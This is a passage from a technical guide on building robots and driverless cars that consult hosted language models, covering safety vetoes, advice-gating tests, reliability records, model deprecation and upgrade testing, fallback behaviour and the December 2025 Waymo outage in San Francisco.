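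The delivery robot's list should depend on its situation. "Take lift B" is acceptable if the robot is on a floor that lift B serves, and "go through the door" is acceptable only if the door doesn't lock behind it. The builder can write these rules in ordinary code and test each one before the robot starts work. But an answer can pass all three checks and still be wrong. In the driverless car's case, "no" was a valid reply to a yes-or-no question, and such a car has to be able to resume a journey.

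### A separate controller that can veto

The next check looks at the consequences of the action. The best-known design for it is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
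- a simple safety controller that performs modestly and that engineers can verify thoroughly
- a switch that lets the complex controller act only while the safety controller could still recover from the result

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose newer flight-control software had a backup derived from the control laws of the older 747.

The switch needs a precise definition of "could still recover". Engineers work out the set of states from which the safety controller can always keep the machine within its limits, and call it the recoverable region. The rule is then:

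allow the action if the state after it is still inside the recoverable region

For the delivery robot, the safety controller can simply be a brake. The robot needs 1 metre to stop and covers 7.5 centimetres in each control step. If a stationary obstacle is 1.2 metres ahead, another step leaves 1.125 metres, so the switch allows it. At 1.05 metres, another step would leave 0.975 metres, too little to stop in, so the switch hands control to the brake. The switch's decision doesn't depend on what the hosted model recommended or why.

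The result depends on what the builder assumes about everything else in the corridor. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot needs 3 metres instead of 1. The builder must also add a margin for errors in the distance sensor and for the time the brakes take to act. The design works only if the robot can reach a safe state. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a car in a fast lane may first have to find somewhere to pull over.

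Waymo describes a similar veto. Its software is designed to reject unsafe paths, and the company tests this with every release. In one example from its letter, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could make that decision using its own sensors, regardless of what the remote assistant believed about the road.

### Testing whether the advice is good enough

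A veto stops dangerous actions but lets through advice that is safe but useless, such as sending the robot to the wrong end of the building. Value-of-advice gating, which predicts an answer's value before requesting it, includes an execution test that is meant to catch such advice.

The learner keeps a low and a high estimate of how well things would go after each possible action. It may follow the advice only if

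low estimate for the advised action ≥ highest high estimate for any action − tolerance

Suppose the robot values taking lift B at between 10 and 14 cents, waiting at between 4 and 8, and turning back at between 2 and 6. With a tolerance of 5 cents, advice passes the first check if its low estimate is no more than 5 cents below the highest estimate for any option, which is 14. The model recommends lift B, which passes because its low estimate is 10. If the estimates are right, no option is worth more than 14 cents, so following the advice can't lose the robot more than 4 cents. In general, the loss from advice that passes this check can't exceed the tolerance if the estimates are right. The advice must also have an average estimate at least as high as that of the robot's own plan.

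Now suppose the model recommends lift C, which the robot has never used and values at 2 to 22 cents. Its average is 12 cents, the same as lift B's, but its low estimate of 2 is far below 22 − 5 = 17, so the robot rejects the advice. The test is strictest for unfamiliar actions, which are often the ones a robot needs advice about.

Shihab and colleagues measured this trade-off by deliberately corrupting some of the answers in BabyAI. The learner followed every corrupted answer without the test, but only about 47% of them with it, along with 65% of the correct answers. In the earlier reliance table, that would be roughly 47% over-reliance and 35% under-reliance. With the same pass rates, the delivery robot would get about 71 of its 100 unusual decisions right. That is better than the 65 it would get right by following all the advice, but hardly better than the 70 it would get right by never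 asking.

When half of the answers were corrupted, the learner earned slightly more reward per episode without the test, about 0.02 more on one task and 0.03 on the other, though the smaller gain could be chance. In BabyAI a wrong move mostly wastes a step, so rejecting good advice reduced the reward more than following bad advice did. For a robot working near stairs, following bad advice would probably do more harm. The builder should set the tolerance according to how much harm each kind of mistake does, and record how much good advice the test rejects as well as how much bad advice it stops.

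A simpler rule is to accept stored advice whenever the learner's uncertainty is low. On a small simulated problem, this rule let through every wrong answer, while the execution test let through 18% of them. A robot can be quite sure of each action's value even when the advised action is a bad one.

The test uses the learner's own estimates, so if the learner is wrong about lift B, it will also be wrong about advice to take it. Shihab and colleagues warn that the test doesn't certify the adviser and the learner's ranges are only approximate.

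### Records for each kind of situation

A record of how often the model's advice has been right provides evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of each action. However, the robot needs a separate record for each kind of situation. In the example above, a single record would settle at 92%, and the robot would accept nearly all the advice. With separate records showing 95% in ordinary situations and 65% in unusual ones, the robot could follow the model only in ordinary situations, which gives the best score in the table.

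BaRe-Mem, the reliability record described in the previous section, does this without a fixed list of situations. Feng and colleagues take the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar questions, and learn a score from past answers that someone has checked:

score = adviser's record on similar questions + evidence from the answer itself + a constant

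The software then converts the score into a chance that the answer is right:

chance = Φ(score ÷ √(1 + uncertainty))

Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability, such as 50% for a score of 0 and 84% for a score of 1. When the software has data on few similar questions, the uncertainty is large, which moves the probability towards 50%.

The calculation is easy to follow by hand with one adviser, one kind of question and a starting uncertainty of 1. The score is then (right − wrong) ÷ (1 + answers checked), and the uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1 + answers checked):

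| Checked answers so far | Score | Uncertainty | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Two right | 0.67 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Two right, one wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |

In this simplified version, the figure for an adviser that was never wrong would level off at 84%, so the figures are better for comparing sources than as literal probabilities.

BaRe-Mem compares the advice with working alone and also gives less weight to less reliable advisers. Feng and colleagues tested this weighting without the option of working alone. As the share of misleading answers rose, that version eventually did worse on the harder questions than ignoring advice altogether, because it had to follow an adviser even when all of them were bad. Majority voting got worse even faster.

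With both parts, the results also held on a second model, Phi-4, which scored 63.4% alone on the harder questions. When all the planned answers were misleading, it scored 48.3% if it always used the advice and 65.0% with the record, which supported using the advice on only 18% of questions. On easier sets covering mathematics, programming and reading, the record supported using the advice on more than 80% of questions throughout, and misleading answers did little harm.

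Accuracy improved clearly when Feng and colleagues recorded the outcomes of only about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total. In a separate test, a lead agent used the record to choose which worker should get each part of a task. It completed more tasks than an agent that chose workers by their total number of past successes. This supports keeping records by situation, although the test involved answering questions from text rather than taking physical actions.

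A hosted model's internals can't be inspected, so a table of success rates for each kind of question is a reasonable substitute for BaRe-Mem. The rows might cover signs, lifts, blocked doors and anything the robot doesn't recognise. Estimating a 65% success rate in one row to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 350 checked answers. If a tenth of the answers are unusual and staff check at random, they would have to check about 3,500 to get 350 unusual ones, so it is better to check the unusual ones first.

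### Confidence and second opinions

A language model's statement of how sure it is can't reliably replace the records. Shihab and colleagues note that a model's confidence is often only weakly related to whether it is right. A model produces "I am 95% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, by generating likely text, so the number needn't match any measured success rate.

How much a confident answer should count depends on how often the model is equally confident when it is wrong:

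new odds = old odds × (share of right answers given confidently ÷ share of wrong answers given confidently)

Suppose the model is right 65% of the time in unusual situations, and is confident in 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Confidence then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the chance from 65% to less than 68%. If the model were confident in only 10% of its wrong answers, the chance would rise to 94%. The builder can find out how often right and wrong answers are confident only by checking past answers, so stated confidence can only supplement a reliability record.

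Asking the same model again looks like a second opinion and mostly isn't. If three answers were independent and each had a 65% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 72% of the time. But one model tends to repeat its errors. If the three answers are identical on 80% of questions and independent on the rest, the majority is right only 66% of the time, for three times the price:

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 72% = 66%

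Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a question is misleading enough that each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three independent answers is right 35% of the time.

Asking the model the same question again can show the robot that the model is unreliable on that question. If it recommends lift B once and lift C the next time, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers give the robot much less information. Asking a different company's model may help more, though models from different companies can share errors too.

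A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. A signal from the lift's own control system is a better check than a second reading of the same blurred photograph by a model or a person. Several sources can also agree and be wrong. In Austin, four other cars drove past the stopped bus before the assistant replied, and another followed the Waymo past it. Software that treated other drivers' behaviour as confirmation would have wrongly concluded that the car could pass.

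### If the robot can spot bad advice, why does it need any?

One objection to all these checks is that a robot able to recognise every bad answer wouldn't need the model, because it could check each possible action and choose one that passed. If the robot can't recognise bad answers, it seems unqualified to filter them.

The robot only has to recognise dangerous answers, not every bad one, and ruling out a dangerous action is often much easier than finding a good one. The delivery robot needs only a distance and a speed to veto "drive forward", but it would have to read a sign, understand it and connect it with the map to come up with "take the service lift, because the sign says this one is closed until Friday". A robot with a reliable brake can therefore benefit from advice it couldn't have thought of and can't fully judge. Some wrong answers will get through and waste its time, but the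 execution test and the records can reduce their number.

The school bus case shows where this reply fails. It works when the robot can test the advice against something it can measure for itself, as Waymo's car did with the cyclist. In Austin, the car asked the assistant whether the bus's signals were active, and the answer determined which actions were allowed. A collision check would not catch a wrong answer, because the lane beside a stopped bus can be empty. The relevant veto is "don't pass a school bus with active signals", which depends on the same answer. If the car's software took that answer as true, the veto could not have stopped the car. The NTSB hasn't established that this is what happened, but any system that lets an adviser supply the facts its safety rules depend on has the same weakness.

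A builder can reduce the danger by making the rule unequal. "Yes" from the assistant can be enough to keep the car waiting, while "No" alone isn't enough to release it. The evidence needed for release depends on the costs:

go if chance the signals are active < cost of waiting ÷ (cost of waiting + cost of passing wrongly)

Suppose passing wrongly is only 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then pass only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that chance starts at 50% and the assistant is right 99% of the time, a "No" lowers it to 1%, which is still ten times too high. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 0.01%, which is low enough, but two people looking at the same poor picture aren't independent. The car should stay where it is until its own cameras show that the arms have folded away, or until the bus drives off. As a result,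 it will sometimes hold up traffic for a parked bus that has no signals on.

Tests of a veto should therefore include false facts as well as unsafe paths. A car that refuses to drive into a cyclist has passed only the easier of these two tests. For the delivery robot, the equivalent of the school bus is a door that locks behind it. If the robot relies on the model to identify such doors, its rule about them works only when the model interprets a photograph correctly. Before the robot starts work, the builder should record on the map whether each door locks, and have the robot treat any door without a record as one that does.

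## Handling changes in the model

The delivery robot's parser, deadlines, reliability records and asking policy fit one model, and the robot will probably outlast it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. A robot that works for five years will need several models in succession, and its builder won't always hear about a change in advance.

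### Four kinds of change

Providers usually give each release its own name. Many also offer a general name, such as "gemini-flash-latest", that leads to whichever release is recent. Google Cloud calls this an auto-updated alias. Version pinning means using the name of a single release, and it deals with only one of the four ways in which a model's answers can change:

| Kind of change | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
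|---|---|---|
| A new release under the same name | Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model in January 2026 and again in May | Yes, if the provider respects the pinned name |
| Retirement of an old release | OpenAI shuts down o3 on 11 December 2026 | No, it only delays the change |
| An unannounced change or fault in how the provider runs the model | A host stores the model's parameters less precisely to save money | No |
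| Ordinary variation | The same prompt produces "take lift B" and then "take lift C" | No |

Providers don't always serve the model a customer has pinned. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The calls kept succeeding, even for builders who had pinned the older model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google had released Argon in October as its most capable model. Carbon can generate more reasoning on complex tasks, so Google tells customers to review their timeouts.

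An error would be safer for a control loop than an answer from a substitute model, because the delivery robot treats a failed call as missing advice, while an answer from the wrong model looks normal. If the provider returns the name of the model that answered, the robot should log it every time and alert a person when it changes.

Ordinary variation occurs because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. Developers used to limit this by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token, but that option is disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Google advises customers to remove the setting. Before comparing two versions, a builder should therefore send the test questions to the old version twice. If its answers differ on 4%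 of the questions, a 5% difference between the old and new versions means very little.

### How much notice a builder gets

OpenAI promises longer notice than the other providers compared here. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other companies' models, promises two weeks in its *Model Support Policy*.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
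| OpenAI, specialised versions | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. It gives no reason in its list of retirements. One customer on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

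Google's notice before shutting down a model varies. According to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on its developer forum, previews get at least two weeks, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 11 days in early 2026. Robot builders are especially exposed to short notice because Google has released its robot planners as previews. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 got 16 days' notice and its successor, 1.6, got 32. Version 1.6 and o3 were the two most successful planners in the two-armed robot test described earlier. Google has already shut down 1.6, and o3 has less than a week left.

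A company between the builder and the provider can switch models before the provider retires the old one. Retell AI (2026), which runs a platform for voice agents, moved customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model in May, six months before Google stopped serving the older model. Retirement dates can also differ between cloud platforms that offer the same model, so a builder has to check the date for the platform the robot calls. OpenAI's list of models includes shutdown dates for some of them, and the robot's software can read these every day.

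### Detecting a change nobody announced

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that hosted models change. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 improved at questions that required several pieces of knowledge, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

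Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that the original test had used only primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual guess looked like a large loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composites and got the 84% and 51% figures. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that test, so the critics' explanation still fits June's 51% but not March's 84%.

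The coding result also partly measured format. The June version tended to wrap its code in the markup that chat programs use for display, and the study counted code as a failure if it wouldn't run without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor's post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They were right that a change in behaviour doesn't prove a loss of capability. But a control loop depends on behaviour, because the robot can't use even a correct answer if its parser can't read it.

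A fault at the provider can change the answers even when the model's parameters stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded some of Claude's answers since August. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different prompt length. The model's name never changed, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

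Researchers have since developed statistical tests that a customer can run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely each possible token was. These vary slightly between identical calls, but their average over many calls is steady. The test requests a single token per call and compares the averages from two dates. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning (one small adjustment to the model's parameters), and it costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

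*AgentProv* (2026) tests behaviour closer to what an agent does. It offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one the model picks. Suppose the trusted version splits its choices 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% among four tools, and the version under test splits them 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The difference is the sum of the squared gaps:

0.3² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.14

To find out whether chance could explain this, the software pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference of 0.14 or more, the two versions probably differ. The full test adds up the results from many such prompts.

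A test of this kind needs a reference to compare against. A reseller's customer can use the original provider's API, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost test for services that pass requests on to another company's model. If the original provider may have changed the model, the only reference is answers the builder saved earlier. Dishonest hosts are harder to catch, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix two models to make the difference harder to see.

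The builder learns fairly little from even a reliable alarm. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a customer tests a combination of the model's version, its numerical precision and the provider's settings. From the text of the answers, the customer can't tell which of these changed, whether anyone intended the change, or whether the model got worse at the customer's task. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts both missed changes and false alarms as errors. If the model never changed, a daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year, whereas one at the 0.1% level would raise about one every three years. The delivery robot's builder should use the stricter level and respond to an alarm by measuring the model's accuracy again on the robot's own questions.

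### Eight months of the adviser tool

When Anthropic launched its adviser tool on 9 April 2026, the example code paired Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as the adviser. Anthropic's documentation paired Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 by September, and Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 by December. By then, Anthropic had released four new versions of Opus since 4.6. The original pair still works, and Anthropic won't retire either model before February 2027, so a builder who pinned both at launch will have had at least nine months without having to change models.

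A developer who followed the examples would have had to deal with more than new model names. The developer's software can read advice from Opus 4.8, but advice from Opus 5 or 5.5 comes back encrypted, and only the cheaper model receives it in readable form. The developer therefore can't check the advice for forbidden actions before the cheaper model receives it, and has to check what that model does next instead.

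The limit on consultations has also changed meaning. In September, it applied to each request. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now applies to a whole turn, which can include several requests. With a limit of three, a turn of four requests could previously include up to 12 consultations and can now include at most three.

Switching to a newer model can also limit who decides when to ask for advice. The documentation describes a way to force a consultation on a particular request, but Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and several other recent models reject such requests. A learned policy like ARIA, which makes that decision instead of the cheaper model, would need another way to deliver the advice with these models.

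### How a better model can make the loop worse

In the earlier example, the delivery robot did best by asking the hosted model only in ordinary situations, where the model was right 95% of the time, and relying on itself in unusual ones. Suppose a new version is right 93% of the time in ordinary situations and 90% in unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.7%, up from 92.0%. These are the robot's right decisions out of 1,000:

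| Model and asking policy | Ordinary (of 900) | Unusual (of 100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, asked only in ordinary situations | 855 | 70 | 92.5% |
| New model, asked only in ordinary situations | 837 | 70 | 90.7% |
| New model, asked in all situations | 837 | 90 | 92.7% |

The better model makes the robot perform worse until the builder changes the policy on when the robot asks for advice, because the robot uses the new model only in situations where that model is worse than the old one. The robot's records won't correct this, because the robot never asks the new model about unusual situations.

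If the robot does ask the new model, a record inherited from the old one can still keep it from following the advice. Suppose staff had checked 350 of the old model's answers in unusual situations and found 65% of them right. If the software adds the new model's results to that record, staff will have to check about 88 more answers before the combined figure passes the local controller's 70%. Each version should have its own record, with the old one used at most as a rough starting point.

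Deadlines are also suited to a particular model. At 200 tokens a second, an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning would lengthen the robot's typical call from 1.5 seconds to 6.5, and the answer would arrive too late to decide which side to pass the trolley. A change in a default setting can cause this delay without any change in the robot's code.

Parsers usually break more visibly. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that used different names for its tools and edited selected lines instead of rewriting whole files. Developers whose software read the agent's commands had 18 days before the old version shut down. But some mismatches produce no error. Google Cloud warns that if a developer's software returns a tool's result to a recent Gemini model under the wrong name or identifier, the model usually returns an empty answer marked as a normal finish.

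Few measurements directly compare working agents before and after an upgrade. The closest come from Anthropic, which tested a short reminder that the cheaper model hadn't yet consulted its adviser. Adding the reminder before the model's second turn raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus. On tasks where a model would normally have first asked at its seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The test compared models of different sizes, not successive releases of one model, but it supports Monteiro and colleagues' finding on uncertainty thresholds that a good rule for one model can be a bad rule for another. Developers on OpenAI's forum also report that voice agents got worse between releases, though their complaints don't show how common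 the problem is.

### Upgrading in stages

Google Cloud's migration guide recommends testing the code first, then the quality of the answers, then the system's behaviour under load, and only then exposing the new model to live traffic. For the delivery robot, the steps could be these:

1. **Fixed test set.** Staff collect situations from the robot's own logs, with plenty of the unusual ones, and record the right action for each. Both versions answer all of them.
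2. **Replay.** The software sends logged questions to the new version and runs the answers through the real parser, deadlines and safety checks.
3. **Silent trial.** The new version receives live questions alongside the old one, but the robots act only on the old one's answers. Engineers often call this shadow mode.
4. **Gradual release.** Two robots of the forty use the new version, then ten, then all of them.
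5. **A way back.** The builder can return every robot to the old version at once.

Replay can't show what would have happened if the robot had followed different advice. If the new model recommends lift C where the robot took lift B, everything in the log after that point follows from taking lift B. The silent trial has the same limitation, though it does measure latency on the real network at busy times. Only the gradual release tests the consequences of the new advice, so it should start with robots that work away from stairs and locking doors.

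A silent trial doubles the number of calls. At the round prices used earlier, that adds $19.20 a day for the forty robots, or about $270 over two weeks, which is cheap compared with sending staff to rescue stuck robots.

To be able to roll back an upgrade, the builder should treat the model's name, the prompt, the parser, the thresholds, the reliability records and the asking policy as one package. Restoring the old model with the new thresholds would create a third system that nobody has tested. Rollback also becomes impossible once the provider retires the old model. If testing and replay take two weeks, the silent trial two and the gradual release three, the upgrade takes 49 of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives, and it would not fit into a 14-day notice period. It is better to start when a suitable replacement appears than to wait for the retirement notice.

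### How many cases to test

Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time and the builder wants to detect a fall to 85%. Two kinds of mistake are possible. The test might report a difference when there is none, and the usual 5% level limits the chance of that to 1 in 20. It might also miss a real fall. A test with 80% power detects the fall four times out of five. The number of cases needed for each version is roughly

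cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 90% and 85%, this gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 = about 680

Smaller falls need far more cases:

| Fall from 90% to | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 |
| 85% | About 680 |
| 88% | About 3,800 |

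With only 100 cases per version, the test would detect a fall to 85% less than a fifth of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would give a builder almost no evidence that such a fall hadn't happened.

The calculation applies separately to each kind of situation the builder cares about. The forty robots ask 1,600 questions a day, so they could supply 680 cases in less than half a day, but if a tenth of the questions are unusual, collecting 680 unusual ones would take more than four days. Checking 1,360 answers at a minute each would take one person about 23 hours.

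Sending the same questions to both versions saves much of this work, because only the questions that exactly one version gets right affect the comparison. Suppose the old version alone is right on 8% of questions and the new version alone on 3%, which makes the same difference of 5 points. The number of questions is then roughly

7.84 × 0.11 ÷ 0.05² = about 345

Staff can skip the questions on which both versions recommend the same option, since the robot would do the same thing either way. That leaves about 38 questions on which exactly one version is right, plus any on which the versions recommend different wrong options. Staff will have more to judge if the versions disagree more often, so the builder should count the disagreements before deciding how many questions to send.

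### Keeping a model that doesn't change

A builder can avoid forced changes by running a model with open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, on their own computer. Nobody else can retire or reroute that copy. The builder also keeps the option of setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the ordinary variation in the model's output.

The local copy's behaviour stays fixed only if the software around it does too. A new driver, or a new version of the program that runs the model, can change some answers, so the builder has to rerun the fixed test set after each update, including urgent security updates. Someone also has to maintain the computer and replace it when it fails. The strongest models need much more hardware than a single workstation provides, so a local model will usually be weaker than the best hosted one.

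Renting an open-weight model from a host gives less protection. DigitalOcean typically supports only the two or three most recent versions of a model. Hosts also have a financial reason to serve a smaller model or a quantized one, whose parameters are stored less precisely to save memory. But if one host drops the model, the builder can take the same weights to another. The builder can also test whether a host is serving the model it claims to serve by comparing it with a copy on a trusted machine.

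Whether a local model is worth the trouble depends largely on how much each change of hosted model costs. If refitting and testing take an engineer two weeks at $60 an hour, each change costs $4,800. Three changes in three years would cost $14,400, compared with $11,000 for the workstation in the earlier example, before electricity and upkeep. The drawback is that the robot keeps using an old model. If that model misreads handwritten signs when the robot enters service, it will keep misreading them until the builder replaces it, and the replacement will need the same tests as any other.

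## Carrying on without the adviser

Sooner or later the delivery robot will send a question and get no usable answer, whichever model it uses. The robot's software should distinguish the four common causes, because asking again helps with some of them and not with others:

| Failure | What the software receives | Is it worth asking again? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No answer by the deadline for that decision | Only if a second answer could still arrive in time |
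| Rate limit | An error meaning "too many requests", sometimes with a time to wait | Yes, after that time |
| Outage | Errors, or no connection at all | Yes, at longer and longer intervals |
| Spent budget | An error for a used-up quota or spending cap | No, because a person has to raise the limit |

In all four cases the robot still has to do something, so the builder should choose a fallback for each decision before the robot starts work.

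### Choosing a fallback

The robot can continue with its last plan, let the local controller decide, stop, or call a person. Continuing disrupts the delivery least. It is reasonable while the old advice hasn't expired and the facts behind it still hold, so a robot on its way to lift B can keep going for up to 20 seconds.

After that, the choice between the local controller and a person depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the local controller is right 70% of the time in unusual situations and each wrong choice leads to a $2.50 rescue. Letting it decide costs 75 cents on average. Calling an employee costs $1.50, made up of $1 for two minutes of the employee's time and 50 cents for five minutes of the robot's. The robot should therefore try its own choice first, but it should still call a person before doing anything it can't undo, such as going through a door that locks behind it.

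| When the advice fails | First fallback | Second fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is on its way to lift B | Continue, if lift B is still working | Choose a lift locally |
| A trolley stands ahead | Slow down and pass on the wider side | Stop behind it, clear of any doorway |
| A fire door is blocked | Turn back along a known route | Park and call a person |
| A door may lock behind the robot | Stop and call a person | Stay there |

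If the building's wireless network is down, the robot may not be able to reach the model or the employee. It needs a way to get attention without the network, such as a light and a printed telephone number.

### When stopping isn't safe

*J3016* (2021), SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, must be able to reach this condition by itself. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often do so, typically by pulling over, when the cars can't reach a remote assistant in time.

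The definition does not specify where the car should stop. J3016 allows it to stop in its current path or off the road, and the best choice depends on the vehicle and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow shuttle in a town with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

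Stopping a vehicle in the wrong place can be worse than letting it drive on. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stopped in the fast lane, with traffic passing on both sides (Tech Brew, *The day the robotaxis froze*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind, though nobody reported an injury.

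Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) in 2022, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best stop the car can make with its driving system in its current state. The expected one is the best stop the same car could make on the same road if its driving system were working. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car may only be able to stop in the lane, but the expected stop is still on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

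Smith's reason for the split is persuasive. If a minimal risk condition is any stop a car achieves, every car that can brake meets the standard. Regulators haven't fully fixed this problem. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems in June 2026. Two months earlier, SAE's comment on the draft, *ADS* (2026), had pointed out that the text didn't require companies to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place.

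The delivery robot's builder can write down an expected stop in the same way. The robot should wait against a wall, away from doorways, ramps and fire exits. It should also send its questions from such a place when it can, so that it can stay there if no answer comes.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and takes a turn, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and then stay where they are until somebody replies.

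The fullest account of the evening is a filing that Waymo (2026) made to California's transport regulator in January:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
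| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

In the filing, Waymo doesn't explain why the trouble began five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before five that day, so darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence in what their sensors detected, but Waymo doesn't give this as a cause.

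Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car couldn't proceed without help. One car could stop several times, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

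The delays also affected the emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut, says that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation caused a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. Several experts had initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported.

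The company also points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that they can handle a typical dark junction, but weaker evidence that they could have managed without the confirmations, since they presumably requested them at the junctions that were hardest for them.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The timeline supports the idea of a management failure, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars ask for help and wait at the junction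 until a reply came.

According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants regulators to require backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

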